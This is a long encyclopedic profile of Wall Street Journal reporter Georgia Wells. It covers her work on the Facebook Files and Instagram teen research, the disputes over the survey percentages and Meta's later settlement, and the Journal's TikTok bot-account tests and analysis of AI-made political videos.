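# Georgia Wells, technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal

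## Her career, colleagues and awards

Georgia Wells is a technology reporter at The Wall Street Journal in San Francisco, where she mostly covers social media. She is best known for her part in the Facebook Files, a Journal series that began in September 2021 and drew on internal documents from Facebook Inc., which renamed itself Meta that October. The same year, she worked on a Journal investigation that used automated test accounts to record what TikTok showed them. Her 2026 reporting also covers the AI companies OpenAI and xAI.

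Wells did much of this work with others. One award for the TikTok project lists fourteen people, and at least eight reporters worked on the Facebook Files. Her bylines and her own accounts of her work are therefore the main evidence of what she contributed.

A journalist directory's entry, *Georgia Wells*, lists her subjects as the "uses and abuses" of social media and technology in general. The entry and broadcasters' short introductions of her omit her education, her earlier jobs and the year she joined the Journal. She has also covered the consumer internet beyond the big social networks. *Georgia Wells*, a guest page on the website of the Californian public radio station KCRW, lists an undated appearance on the money behind online dating.

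### The Facebook Files

Jeff Horwitz obtained the documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, and led the team that worked through them. The judges of the Deadline Club (2022), an association of New York journalists, counted ten reporters and 17 articles. They described the source material as internal studies, employees' online discussions and drafts of presentations to senior management. The discussions and drafts recorded who had seen the studies' findings and what they proposed to do about them, so the reporters could write about the company's decisions as well as its research.

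Horwitz wrote the opening article, on a programme called XCheck that let celebrities, politicians and other prominent users break the platform's rules with little or no penalty. An internal report had used the phrase "a select few members", but according to Columbia Journalism Review, Horwitz found that the programme covered nearly six million people in 2020. Wells, Horwitz and their colleague Deepa Seetharaman wrote the second article, on the company's research into Instagram and teenagers. Other parts of the series covered human trafficking on the company's platforms and the role of its algorithms in political misinformation and polarisation, according to the judges' comments in *2021 Best in Business Honorees*, the prize list of SABEW, an American association of business journalists.

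Throughout the series, the Journal charged that Facebook knew about its platform's ill effects on users. According to Roush (2022), in *STAT, WSJ among winners of Polk Awards*, a report for the trade site Talking Biz News, the files showed top executives rejecting fixes that they feared might cut profits or cause political friction. In a blog post quoted in *Wall Street Journal: Facebook Long Aware of Platform's Ill Effects on Users*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, which had the reporters on air, Facebook accused the Journal of deliberately mischaracterising its actions and said the series had "conferred egregiously false motives" on its leaders. The company was disputing the Journal's interpretation, and did not disown the documents, at least those on the Instagram research. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, acknowledged that research in an interview with Wells and told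 her he was proud of it.

Wells's share of the work is clearest in the Instagram article, *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic For Teen Girls, Its Research Shows* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), which ran on the front page of the September 15 print edition. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Facebook Files, Part 2* (2021), the podcast episode about the article, she is the only reporter who explains the documents to the host, Kate Linebaugh, and the recorded interview with Mosseri is hers. Linebaugh thanks Horwitz and Seetharaman for their reporting in the closing credits. Wells's name also comes first in the print edition, but Columbia Journalism Review listed Horwitz first, and the order of names is weak evidence of who did the most work.

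### Horwitz and Seetharaman

Horwitz was an investigative reporter for the Associated Press in Washington before he joined the Journal, according to *Jeff Horwitz*, his author page at Penguin Random House. His later book, *Broken Code*, goes further into the documents than the articles did, according to the introduction to Lawfare's podcast interview with him, *Jeff Horwitz on Broken Code and Reporting on Facebook*.

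He has since moved to Reuters, where he still covers Meta. In May 2026 he and Engen Tham won the Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting, which recognises sustained coverage of one subject. Roush (2026), in *Reuters wins two Pulitzers; SF Chronicle and Bloomberg also win*, summarised the winning Reuters series as reporting on Meta's willingness to expose users, including children, to scams and to manipulation by AI. Wells had no part in that prize, which came nearly five years after the Facebook Files began.

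Seetharaman also came to the Journal from a news agency, joining in March 2015 from Reuters, where she had covered the car industry in Detroit and then e-commerce in San Francisco. Her reporting there on the finances of the United Auto Workers union made her a finalist for a Gerald Loeb Award in 2012. She has a bachelor's degree from Northwestern University. Talking Biz News reported these details when she moved from daily coverage of Facebook, LinkedIn and other companies to an enterprise beat on social media, writing longer stories that she originated rather than following the day's news. She was still a Journal technology reporter when the Facebook Files came out, and she appeared on KQED with Wells and Horwitz.

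Wells shared the Loeb Award for the series with Horwitz, Seetharaman, Keach Hagey, Justin Scheck, Newley Purnell, Sam Schechner and Emily Glazer. That makes eight reporters, while the Deadline Club's judges counted ten.

### Awards

Wells won three prizes for work from 2021. Two were Gerald Loeb Awards, which the UCLA Anderson School of Management administers and which rank among the highest honours in American business journalism. Roush (2022), in *NY Times, WSJ both take home three Loeb Awards*, reported that the Facebook Files won in beat reporting and "Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm" won in the explanatory category at the ceremony in New York on September 29, 2022. The organisers' announcement, PR Newswire's *Lifetime Achievement Award presented to Michelle Singletary of The Washington Post* (2022), lists the same names for both teams. One team had eight journalists and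 the other had nine, and Wells was the only person named on two winning entries that year.

Her other named prize is the Philip Meyer Award, which honours journalism that uses the methods of social science. The Journal took first place for "How TikTok Figures You Out", and the judges singled out its use of more than 100 test accounts. *2021 Award Winners*, a list from the American association Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), names fourteen people for the project. Six of them are also among the nine named on the Loeb for TikTok: Rob Barry, Jason French, Frank Matt, Joanna Stern, John West and Wells. Neither list specifies who built the accounts, analysed the videos or wrote the text, so the awards establish that Wells worked on the project but not what she did.

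Several other prizes for the Facebook Files went to the team without naming her:

- The George Polk Award for business reporting went to "Jeff Horwitz and the staff of the Wall Street Journal". Long Island University founded the Polk Awards in 1949 in memory of a CBS correspondent murdered while covering the Greek civil war.
- The Deadline Club gave its 2022 Public Service Award to "Jeff Horwitz and Staff". Its judges wrote that the coverage had forced Facebook to change its core business practices.
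- SABEW's investigative award, in the division for large news organisations, went to The Wall Street Journal, with no individuals named.

When the Loeb was announced, Wells's colleague Purnell wrote on his website, in *We Won a Loeb Award for our Facebook Files Series* (2022), that "our team" had now won it along with the Polk, SABEW and Deadline Club awards. A team member can fairly count the awards that way, but listing them as Wells's personal honours would be misleading, because "staff" can cover both people who wrote one of the 17 articles and people who wrote many.

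SABEW also gave the Journal its General Excellence award for large news organisations. The judges cited the Instagram article by its headline, calling it one of the year's major investigative stories, and praised the automated accounts in the TikTok project. Wells worked on both. The award was for the newspaper as a whole, and the same package included a scoop about share trading by Robert Kaplan of the Dallas Federal Reserve and a report on the break-up of General Electric.

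### What she has said about the work

Most of Wells's public comments about her reporting date from the weeks after the Instagram article. Besides appearing on the Facebook Files podcast and the KQED broadcast, she spoke to Zoe Thomas on the Journal's technology podcast, in the episode *Facebook Downplayed Instagram's Harm to Some Teens*, and to Lizzie O'Leary on What Next: TBD, in *What Instagram Does to Teens*. She was also a guest on the American public television program Amanpour and Company on September 16, 2021, in *Is Instagram Toxic?*

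Wells gave the fullest account to Linebaugh. She said that reading the studies made her ask why the company had kept them private, and whether the public, parents and teenagers ought to know what was in them. One early document had a line near the top about Instagram coming under "increasing scrutiny" over mental health, which Wells took as a good indication that outside pressure had helped push Facebook into studying the question. This was a modest inference from a single line, and she presented it as an inference.

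Wells also reviewed many of the comments employees left on a slide presentation that Facebook's researchers had posted on an internal message board. Colleagues thanked the researchers and called the work important. Linebaugh asked whether anyone had suggested giving the findings to outside researchers, the government or the public. "Nothing. Nothing," Wells answered. She had also not seen anyone discuss how to stop the research from getting out. Facebook said it had discussed releasing the research and decided against it for reasons of confidentiality and privacy. Both accounts can be true, since executives would not settle such a question in a comment thread.

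Wells told Linebaugh that she kept coming back to the researchers' statement that social comparison, the habit of judging one's own worth against the looks, wealth or success of others, "is worse on Instagram". Facebook executives sometimes responded to questions about harm by calling it a problem for the whole industry, but the company's own staff had compared Instagram with its rivals and found it worse. She said executives had for years minimised the effects, deflected questions or called them quite small, and had never publicly acknowledged that in-house research supported what teenage girls were describing.

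She had heard those descriptions first-hand. On *Amanpour and Company* she said that she had spoken to "many, many teen girls" in recent weeks. Anastasia Vlasova, the teenager whose story opens the Instagram article, had quit the app, and others had installed apps to limit their time on it. Wells told Linebaugh that when she read the research she recognised the girls she had been interviewing. A reporter can't learn from such interviews how common an experience is, and one looking for people whom Instagram has hurt will tend to find them. But the interviews gave her a check on the documents from outside the company, and people who could speak on the record about experiences that appeared in the slides only as percentages. Researchers then working at Instagram also told the Journal that they were cautiously optimistic about features in development, such as a prompt to take a break, although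 according to the documents the most vulnerable teenagers could be the hardest to reach.

Wells described the findings more carefully than some of the publicity around them did. The blurb for her conversation with O'Leary said the results of Facebook's research "couldn't be more clear". An entry for the podcast series in the Online Journalism Awards summed up Facebook's response to its own employees' warnings as "Barely anything." Wells told Linebaugh that the effects were not small, and that Instagram could be toxic for many teenagers, especially girls. But she added, without being asked, that the research did not show harm to all users, and that for most teenagers the bad effects seemed manageable and benefits such as self-expression and contact with friends could outweigh them. On television two days after the article first appeared, she quoted the starkest line in the documents, that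 Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teen girls, then explained that the study behind it covered girls who already struggled with such issues.

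## Leaked company research on Instagram and teenagers

The Instagram article went online on September 14, 2021, a day before it appeared in print under a slightly different headline. In *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show*, Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman (2021) argued that Facebook's own researchers had repeatedly found Instagram harmful to a sizeable share of its young users, especially teenage girls, and that executives had played this down in public. The charge against the executives has held up well, but the article should have treated some of the percentages more carefully.

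### What the researchers did and found

The documents recorded research that Facebook ran on its own users for internal use. In 2019 and 2020, its researchers held focus groups, ran online surveys and had users keep diaries. In 2021, they surveyed tens of thousands of people and paired the answers with the company's data on how long they spent on Instagram and what they saw there. The researchers called the project a "teen mental health deep dive" and presented it and its follow-ups to colleagues five times in 18 months.

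According to a slide from March 2020, 32% of teenage girls said that Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. In a study of American and British teenagers, more than 40% of users who had felt unattractive said the feeling began on the app, and about a quarter of those who felt "not good enough" said the same. In the 2019 research, 14% of American boys said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Many teenagers wanted to spend less time on the app but said they couldn't stop.

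The researchers also wrote that social comparison was worse on Instagram than on its rivals because TikTok is built around performance and Snapchat's joke filters keep attention on the face, while Instagram focuses on the body and lifestyle. In March 2021 they proposed showing teenagers less celebrity content about fashion and beauty and more content from close friends. One employee objected on the internal message board that teenagers came to Instagram to see the photogenic top 0.1%. A former executive similarly said, "People use Instagram because it's a competition."

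### What executives said in public

Wells and her colleagues compared this research with the company's public statements. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a congressional hearing that the research he had seen showed that connecting with people through social apps could benefit mental health. In May Mosseri told reporters that the effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, asked Zuckerberg to release the internal research on young people's mental health. Facebook sent them a six-page letter that included none of its own studies. The company wrote that it knew of no consensus on how much screen time was too much and that it kept its research confidential so staff could speak frankly.

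Neither executive's remark was plainly false. Many teenagers in the company's surveys did report benefits, and the kind of survey Facebook had run in 2019 could not measure the size of Instagram's effect. But top executives had reviewed the research, and employees had cited it in a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg, so the company's leaders were sharing only the favourable findings. The letter to the senators is harder to defend, because they had asked for exactly this material. Similarly, when Facebook invited Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, to its headquarters in January 2020 to hear about its efforts against bullying and social pressure, nobody there mentioned internal research showing a problem.

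The article's best evidence about motive concerns Project Daisy, a pilot in which Facebook hid the number of "likes" on users' photos. Teenagers in focus groups had told the company that the counts made them anxious, and the pilot tested whether people felt better without them. "We didn't observe movements in overall well-being measures," employees wrote on a slide for Zuckerberg in 2020. Facebook introduced the change anyway in May 2021, as an option. According to the documents, senior executives had argued that it would make the company look good, and they expected the press and parents to see it as "a strong positive indication that Instagram cares about its users".

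Mosseri acknowledged publicly at the launch that the feature had changed little about how people felt. The episode supports his argument to the Journal that Instagram's problems have no clear-cut solution, because the company had tried to fix something teenagers complained about and found no effect on its broad measures.

### Facebook's rebuttal and the disputed percentages

On September 26, Facebook's head of research published a point-by-point reply, *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), which denied that the studies showed Instagram to be "toxic" for teenage girls. For 11 of the 12 issues on the slide in question, girls who said they had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram made it better than worse. The same was true of boys for all 12. Some of the findings came from only 40 teenagers, and none of the research measured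 causal relationships. According to Raychoudhury, the researchers deliberately highlighted the worst results because they were looking for things to fix, and the slide headlines were shorthand for colleagues who knew the limits of the work.

Much of the dispute is about which group each percentage describes. The best-known line in the article was from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." It came from a survey of Instagram users in six countries. *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*, a web page that reproduces the slides, gives the sample as 22,410 people. Respondents said whether they had had each of six difficult experiences, drawn at random from a list, in the past 30 days. Those who said yes to at least one got follow-up questions about one such experience, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

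Wells explained on television that "one in three" means a third of the girls with a body-image problem. The share of all teenage girls would therefore be a third of the proportion who had the problem. If that proportion were half (an invented figure), the share would be one in six.

Raychoudhury published the full breakdown for girls on several issues. The "worse" figure in the last row is the total minus the other two figures.

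| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about a third |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |

Body image is the exception, and the article's readers could not have known that. But fewer than 150 teenage girls across all six countries answered the body-image questions, according to the company's own notes on the slides in Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. A third of them is fewer than 50 girls. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of seven or eight points either way, and this sample wasn't random.

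The reassuring numbers have the same weakness. Fewer than 200 people of any age answered the follow-up questions on suicide and self-injury, and only some were teenage girls. Facebook could not fairly dismiss the slide's headline as based on too little data and then cite the 38% as reassurance.

The article's figures on suicide came from a different survey, of 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers. Wells and colleagues reported that 13% of the British teenagers who had suicidal thoughts, and 6% of the American ones, traced those thoughts to Instagram. Raychoudhury responded that about 1% of everyone surveyed had suicidal thoughts that they felt had started there. The percentages differ mostly because the company divided by all the teenagers surveyed, while the Journal divided by the small group who had suicidal thoughts. Facebook later gave the actual count as 16 respondents, or 0.6%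 of the 2,605 surveyed.

Facebook's notes also disclosed a mistake in the original chart. The researchers had left out teenagers who reported problems but said that none of those problems began on Instagram, and the company estimated that this alone roughly doubled the percentages. So 13% and 6% are too high even as shares of the teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, and the article's sentence, which repeated the researchers' error, is wrong. The figures on feeling unattractive and "not good enough" appear to come from the same chart, in which case they are too high as well.

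Another disputed slide read "Teens blame Instagram for increases in the rate of anxiety and depression" and described the reaction as unprompted. That finding came from the 40 teenagers in the focus groups, whom Facebook had recruited because they were already struggling with body image, self-esteem or low mood. The moderators' guide included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse, so the reaction may not have been unprompted. According to Raychoudhury, the same teenagers also said that Instagram's overall effect on them was positive, and the Journal left that out.

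The company was right that the research it released did not establish that Instagram caused harm. The research used self-report surveys, and people can be mistaken about how something affects them. A girl who is unhappy for other reasons may blame the app she was looking at. Facebook's researchers had found that teenagers dissatisfied with their lives were more likely to say Instagram made them feel worse. That could be because the app harms vulnerable people, because vulnerable people judge everything more harshly, or both.

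The article had already conceded more than the rebuttal acknowledged. The reporters followed the "one in three" quotation with the words "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues", although Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made explicit that the figure referred to girls with body-image problems. They included the point, which Wells also made on the podcast, that the bad effects were manageable for most teenagers. They also reported, citing two Facebook researchers, that causality was unclear in some findings and that some samples were small.

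The article included these qualifications, but the one about cause and sample size came far down a long text, and the headline had none. "Toxic" was the Journal's own word and appears in none of the research that the article quotes. The reporters also gave no figures for the girls who said Instagram helped (22%) or made no difference (45.5%). With those figures, readers would still have learned that Instagram made a serious problem worse for many girls, and would have had a better idea of how many.

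Later research has not settled the question of cause. Przybylski and Vuorre (2023), in *No evidence linking Facebook adoption and negative well-being*, used well-being data from nearly a million people in 72 countries over 12 years and found no sign that Facebook's spread had brought widespread psychological harm. Because the study looked at Facebook and at whole populations, it has little bearing on teenage girls with body-image problems on Instagram.

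An average can also hide harm to a minority. Bak-Coleman (2021) pointed out in *The thousands of vulnerable people harmed by Facebook and Instagram* that if an app helps the many users who are doing well and hurts the few who are not, the average barely changes. This is how the company's surveys and the reassuring population studies could both be right, though it doesn't show that they are.

### The release of the slides

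Facebook gave Congress two of the slide decks on September 29 and published them the same day, with its own notes beside almost every slide. Some notes corrected errors, and others criticised the researchers' wording. In the deck on teenagers' mental health, the company wrote that "effect" was the wrong word for what the study had found and that evaluating "harm" was not really the study's purpose. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* remarked on the length of the notes.

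The Journal then published six documents itself in *Facebook's Documents About Instagram and Teens, Published* (2021), which let outsiders at least partly check the article against the research. Both of Facebook's decks dated from the autumn of 2019, so its annotations do not cover the body-image work of 2020 or the large surveys of 2021. The surveys are the more interesting omission because they did not rely only on users' memories of what they had seen and how long they had spent on the app.

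### Compulsive use of Facebook

On November 5, Wells, again named first in the byline, reported with Seetharaman and Horwitz on what the company called "problematic use" of Facebook itself. The company's researchers applied the term to people who couldn't control the time they spent on Facebook and whose sleep, work, parenting or relationships suffered as a result. They did not regard this as a clinical addiction. The House Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce later included the full article, headlined *Is Facebook Bad for You?*, in its hearing record, *Documents for the record* (2024).

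In 2018 the researchers surveyed 20,000 American users and matched their answers to records of their Facebook activity. About 3% reported serious problems with sleep, work or relationships that they linked to Facebook and found hard to change. These users opened the app about 15 more times a day than the average user but spent only 18 minutes longer on it. A 2019 survey used a broader definition, which included feelings of guilt and loss of control, and found a share of 12.5% worldwide. The American figure was about 10%, so the broader definition may account for most of the rise from 3%.

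According to the rest of the headline, Facebook is bad for about 360 million people, a figure reached by applying 12.5% to more than 2.9 billion users. That is a large claim to base on a survey answer, and "bad for you" is stronger than what the researchers concluded. They had written that they couldn't tell whether Facebook disturbed people's sleep or people who slept badly turned to Facebook. The reporters included this, along with both percentages and the change of definition. They also reported that Facebook had shut down the team working on the problem in late 2019, after adopting some of its suggestions.

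The company, by then renamed Meta, accused the Journal of using its documents selectively. In *The WSJ Report Ignores Our Approach to Well-Being Research*, Raychoudhury (2021) wrote that the company had never stopped working on well-being, that it had launched nearly ten tools to help people since 2018, and that the main study in the article had been public since May 2019. That study, *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* by Cheng, Burke and Davis, reports the survey of 20,000 people. The charge of secrecy is therefore weaker here than it was for Instagram. But the published study was the source of the 3% figure, and the company had kept the 12.5% figure internal.

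Meta's objections to the higher figure were more technical, and better. In *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), its annotated copy of the research, Meta pointed out that the questions presupposed a problem. One asked how often people found it difficult to manage their time on Facebook, and such wording can push the numbers up. The researchers had put the figure at around 25% in India and the Philippines, but Meta warned against comparing countries because the survey's designers had done little to check that people in different places understood the questions in the same way.

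### Consequences for Meta

The fastest result came before the end of September, when Facebook paused its planned Instagram for children under 13. Mosseri had told the Journal that the product was still in the works. State attorneys general had opposed it before the article appeared, so the research added to existing pressure. The article also prompted a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing on September 30, at which Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, was due to testify. Haugen testified before a House subcommittee in December.

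Eight attorneys general from both parties later led an investigation of Meta. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) traced the investigation to newspaper reports, first by the Journal, on what the company knew about Instagram and teenagers. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, and nine other attorneys general brought cases in their own states. The federal suit went well beyond the 2021 articles, accusing Meta of deliberately designing features that addict children and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

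California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey tried the case before a jury in Oakland, California, in August 2026. According to Law360's *'Profits Won'*, the states' lawyer told jurors that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health, a claim close to the one the Journal had made five years earlier. Meta called its safety practices the best in the industry. The two sides announced a settlement on August 26, the day after Mosseri began testifying and before Zuckerberg could testify. The jury therefore did not decide whether Instagram harmed teenagers or whether Meta concealed it.

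The settlement resolves the claims of 47 states, and 51 attorneys general joined it, including some from outside the states. The widely reported $17 billion is a maximum. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026), and owes the other $5 billion only if other large social media companies agree to comparable protections for young users. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that the judge approved the agreement with the 29 states in the federal case the same day. Meta described the terms as "building on our longstanding efforts to empower parents and support teens", in a statement quoted in Ortutay and Chan's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

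Meta must strictly cap children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook and stop sending them push notifications during school hours. It must also do more to determine users' ages and to keep material on eating disorders and self-harm away from young people. Finally, it must limit features that encourage social comparison, such as "like" counts. Project Daisy had hidden those counts without any measurable gain in overall well-being.

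## Tests and data analysis of what TikTok shows

The Facebook Files relied on Facebook's research on its own users. For the TikTok project the same year, the Journal's reporters ran their own experiment. They set up more than 100 automated test accounts, or bots, and recorded what TikTok showed each one in its For You feed, the main stream of videos that an algorithm chooses for each user. The results are good evidence of what TikTok would show a child who watched in a certain way, but they reveal little about how many children saw such a feed.

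### How the 2021 test worked

According to Christianity Daily's *Social Media App TikTok Exposed Minors To Videos Featuring Inappropriate Content*, each account had a date of birth and its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The reporters registered 31 of the accounts as 13- to 15-year-olds.

The reporters also gave each account a set of interests but did not disclose them to TikTok. Each bot paused on or rewatched videos whose hashtags or images matched its interests. According to *TikTok's Secretive Algorithm Unpacked by The Wall Street Journal*, a summary by the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, TikTok first showed popular videos of many kinds, then narrowed the selection as the bot's viewing revealed its interests. Guillaume Chaslot, the founder of the monitoring project Algotransparency, told the Journal that such an algorithm could "learn your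 vulnerabilities much faster".

The bots collected hundreds of thousands of videos and thumbnail images, far too many to sort by hand. The team used machine learning, including image classification (software that labels pictures by what they show), to work out what each feed contained. Such software makes mistakes, so any percentage it produces is an estimate.

The Journal concluded that the time a user spends on a video was enough by itself to reshape the feed, though TikTok can also use likes, follows and shares. A teenager could get more videos about drugs just by spending time on such videos, without searching for drugs, following anyone or pressing a button.

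### What the teenage accounts saw

The Journal presented its first findings in a video. Rob Barry, Wells, John West, Joanna Stern and Jason French then wrote about the younger accounts in "How TikTok Serves Up Sex and Drug Videos to Minors", published in September 2021. TikTok had shown at least 569 videos about drugs to one account with a stated age of 13, a figure The Christian Post repeated in *TikTok exposed minors to hundreds of explicit videos featuring sexual content*.

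Another account lingered on sexual videos. According to IBTimes' *How TikTok's Algorithm Traps Minors Into Sex, Drugs Video Loops*, the account ended up in a part of the app that users call "KinkTok", and at one point more than 90% of its feed was about bondage and sex. Other videos in the teenage accounts' feeds concerned rape and sexual fetishes. Wells discussed the results as a guest on iHeartPodcasts' *How TikTok Exposes Drug and Sex Videos to Minors*. The episode's description also mentions eating disorders.

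Of the two best-known numbers, the 90% is a share of the feed at one point, not of everything the account saw. The 569 is a count of drug videos, so its meaning depends on how many videos the account watched in total. As hypothetical examples, drugs would have made up almost half of the feed if the account had watched 1,200 videos, but less than a tenth if it had watched 6,000. Even the lower share would be a lot for a 13-year-old, but the feed would not have narrowed to one subject.

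According to IBTimes, TikTok recommended 1,276 videos to the account with the sexual videos and later removed 616 of them, or 48%.

### TikTok's reply and its later changes

TikTok declined to discuss individual videos. Its spokesperson said the app did not distinguish between videos it served to adults and to minors, and that the company was looking for better ways to filter content for younger users. TikTok said the bots' activity "in no way represents the behavior and viewing experience of a real person", but that it was reviewing how to keep "even highly unusual viewing habits" from creating "negative cycles", especially for the young.

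The objection about behaviour is fair, but it does not affect the finding about age. TikTok recommended the videos even though it knew the birth date each account had given. A single account, however oddly it behaved, would have been enough to show that no reliable barrier existed.

Politicians took up the findings quickly. Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*, a prize entry for the project, lists several responses:

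- Senator Amy Klobuchar cited the reporting in a Senate Commerce Committee panel.
- Senator John Thune said it had strengthened the case for a bipartisan bill that would make platforms offer an alternative to their opaque algorithms.
- A House Oversight subcommittee wrote to TikTok's chief executive for more information about the algorithm and what it served to children.
- Eight state attorneys general opened an investigation into harm to young people.

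According to the same entry, TikTok made several changes to the control people have over the algorithm while still disputing the Journal's method.

On December 16, 2021, TikTok announced further work on its recommendations in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations*. It was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or break-ups, videos that it said "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". It was also trying to detect when the system was recommending only a very narrow range of material, and developing a filter that would let users block chosen words and hashtags. Users could already mark a video "Not interested".

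The announcement doesn't mention the Journal, so only its timing suggests that the reporting influenced it. But TikTok now described the problem much as the reporters had, saying that a feed could do harm through repetition even when each video in it was allowed. Its examples did not include drugs or sexual material, and none of the measures was specific to teenagers.

Such controls also put the work on the user, and their effect may not last. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested TikTok's controls with bots. The researchers "cloned" the bots' accounts, so that two accounts had the same history and differed only in what they did next. When accounts stopped signalling disinterest in a topic and began watching videos about it again, many of their feeds "relapsed" and the topic dominated them again. A teenager who blocks diet videos but later watches a few in a bad week is in roughly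 that position.

### What test accounts can prove

The judges of the Philip Meyer Award admired the 2021 project for combining simulation with large-scale analysis, which they called an important extension of social science methods. They also valued the video because it let people without technical training see the extreme material shown to the bots. According to IRE, the judges wrote that "in some cases" the algorithm had sent a bot down a rabbit hole of dark or dangerous content. The feeds that made headlines were therefore among the more extreme of more than 100.

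The investigation was praised for what it uncovered, and its design suited that purpose. The reporters knew each account's stated age, its assigned interests and everything it watched, which they could not have known about a real teenager. They could also compare feeds, because the accounts had different interests. When an account that lingers on drug videos gets more of them, and one that lingers on sexual videos gets more of those, the viewing is the most likely cause.

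Generalizing from the bots to real users is harder. A bot pauses every time its assigned interest comes up, while a person gets bored, laughs at something else, follows friends and puts the phone down. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) discussed the Journal's project among other bot studies and argued that automated accounts may lack the authenticity and diversity of real users. The error could run in either direction, though, because real teenagers also give TikTok signals that the Journal's bots did not, by liking, sharing and following.

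Vombatkere and colleagues worked mainly with records of 9.2 million video views, which 347 real users had obtained from TikTok under European data protection law and donated to researchers. The team counted a recommendation as personalised if it was connected to something the user had done or seen before, such as a hashtag shared with a video the user had liked. By that measure, TikTok drew on users' interests for between 30% and 50% of their first thousand videos.

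This is far from a feed that is 90% about one subject, which suggests that the Journal's worst cases were unusual. It doesn't show how unusual they were, because the range is an average over volunteers, and a small group of teenagers with very narrow feeds would barely change it. The study also did not measure how much of what the volunteers saw was harmful.

Researchers have also disagreed about the Journal's emphasis on watch time. A 2022 study by Boeker and Urman, which also used bots, found that following a creator had the most influence on the feed. In the donated records, liking and following mattered most. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, repeated the earlier bot experiments in January and February 2025 and found that watch time had the most influence. But when they requested the bots' data from TikTok, the viewing history was almost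 complete while most of the likes and follows were missing, so the algorithm may never have received them.

It remains unclear which user actions influence a feed most, but the Journal's claim doesn't depend on the answer. Watching can be enough to steer a feed even if following steers it faster, and all of these studies found that watching has some effect.

The age of the 2021 results is a more serious problem for anyone citing them today. Mosnar and colleagues concluded that the findings of one-off tests often hold only for a short time, because TikTok's algorithm, features and videos keep changing. Slightly different topics, or a different way of measuring how similar two feeds were, could also reverse a result. When the researchers ran two bots that behaved identically, the hashtags in the bots' feeds overlapped by only 10% on average, compared with 35% in the 2022 study. A single account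 is therefore weak evidence of what another account with the same habits would be shown.

Repeating the work took the team about nine person-months, partly because earlier researchers had published incomplete code or none, and TikTok banned some of the bots. A newspaper that wanted to find out whether TikTok had fixed the problem would have to run the whole experiment again, preferably with several accounts for each interest.

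Others have continued to test the feeds of accounts posing as teenagers. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) used automated and manual tests. Its researchers also worked with members of Algos Victima, a group of French families who hold TikTok responsible for exposing their children to videos about depression, self-harm and suicide. Unlike the tests, the families can describe what happened to a real child. But they came together because they believed their children had been harmed, so their testimony, like the tests, cannot show how common such harm is.

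### AI-made political videos in 2024

In August 2024, three months before the American presidential election, Wells, West and their colleagues published an analysis of political falsehoods on TikTok, this time studying accounts run by other people. They found thousands of videos containing political lies and hyperbole among the ordinary political news and light-hearted election memes. They traced the videos to 91 accounts run from China, Iran, Nigeria and Vietnam. Political Wire's *Foreign TikTok Networks Are Pushing Political Lies* (2024) quotes the Journal's description of the accounts as "tied together in complex ways".

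Anti-Trump videos made with the help of AI were prominent among them, according to Graphika's *Election 2024*. Jack Stubbs, chief intelligence officer of Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, commented on the findings for the Journal's article.

Investigators usually connect accounts of this kind by looking for behaviour that independent users are unlikely to share, such as posting at the same moments, repeating the same spoken passages or reusing the same footage. Enough overlap makes a common operator likely, but it does not identify the operator or the motive. AI makes a common operator harder to infer, because strangers who use the same tools and copy the same successful videos can produce very similar work.

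American intelligence officials had warned of a possible flood of AI-fuelled fake news from foreign actors, which suggests governments. But Wells and West discussed the investigation in an episode of the Journal's technology podcast titled *Fake TikTok Accounts Push Election Lies for Profit and Chaos*, whose description mentioned only "possible reasons" for the videos. The motive matters because someone who wants money from views will post whatever attracts viewers, and may not care who wins.

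The Washington Free Beacon treated the report as further evidence against a Chinese-owned app that Congress wanted to separate from the Chinese Communist Party. The evidence does not support that conclusion, because only one of the four countries was China, and an account run from China is not necessarily controlled by TikTok's owner or the Chinese government.

TikTok had suggested videos from the 91 accounts to users more than 108 million times, or nearly 1.2 million times per account. The main objection to the 2021 test does not apply to this number, because it counts recommendations to TikTok's actual users and needs no assumption about how they behave. But one person can receive many suggestions, so the number does not show how many people received the videos, or whether anyone believed them. The reporters had started from false videos and traced the accounts behind them. This is a sensible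 way to find a network, but it cannot establish what share of TikTok's political content was false, or whether lies about Trump were more common than lies about other candidates.

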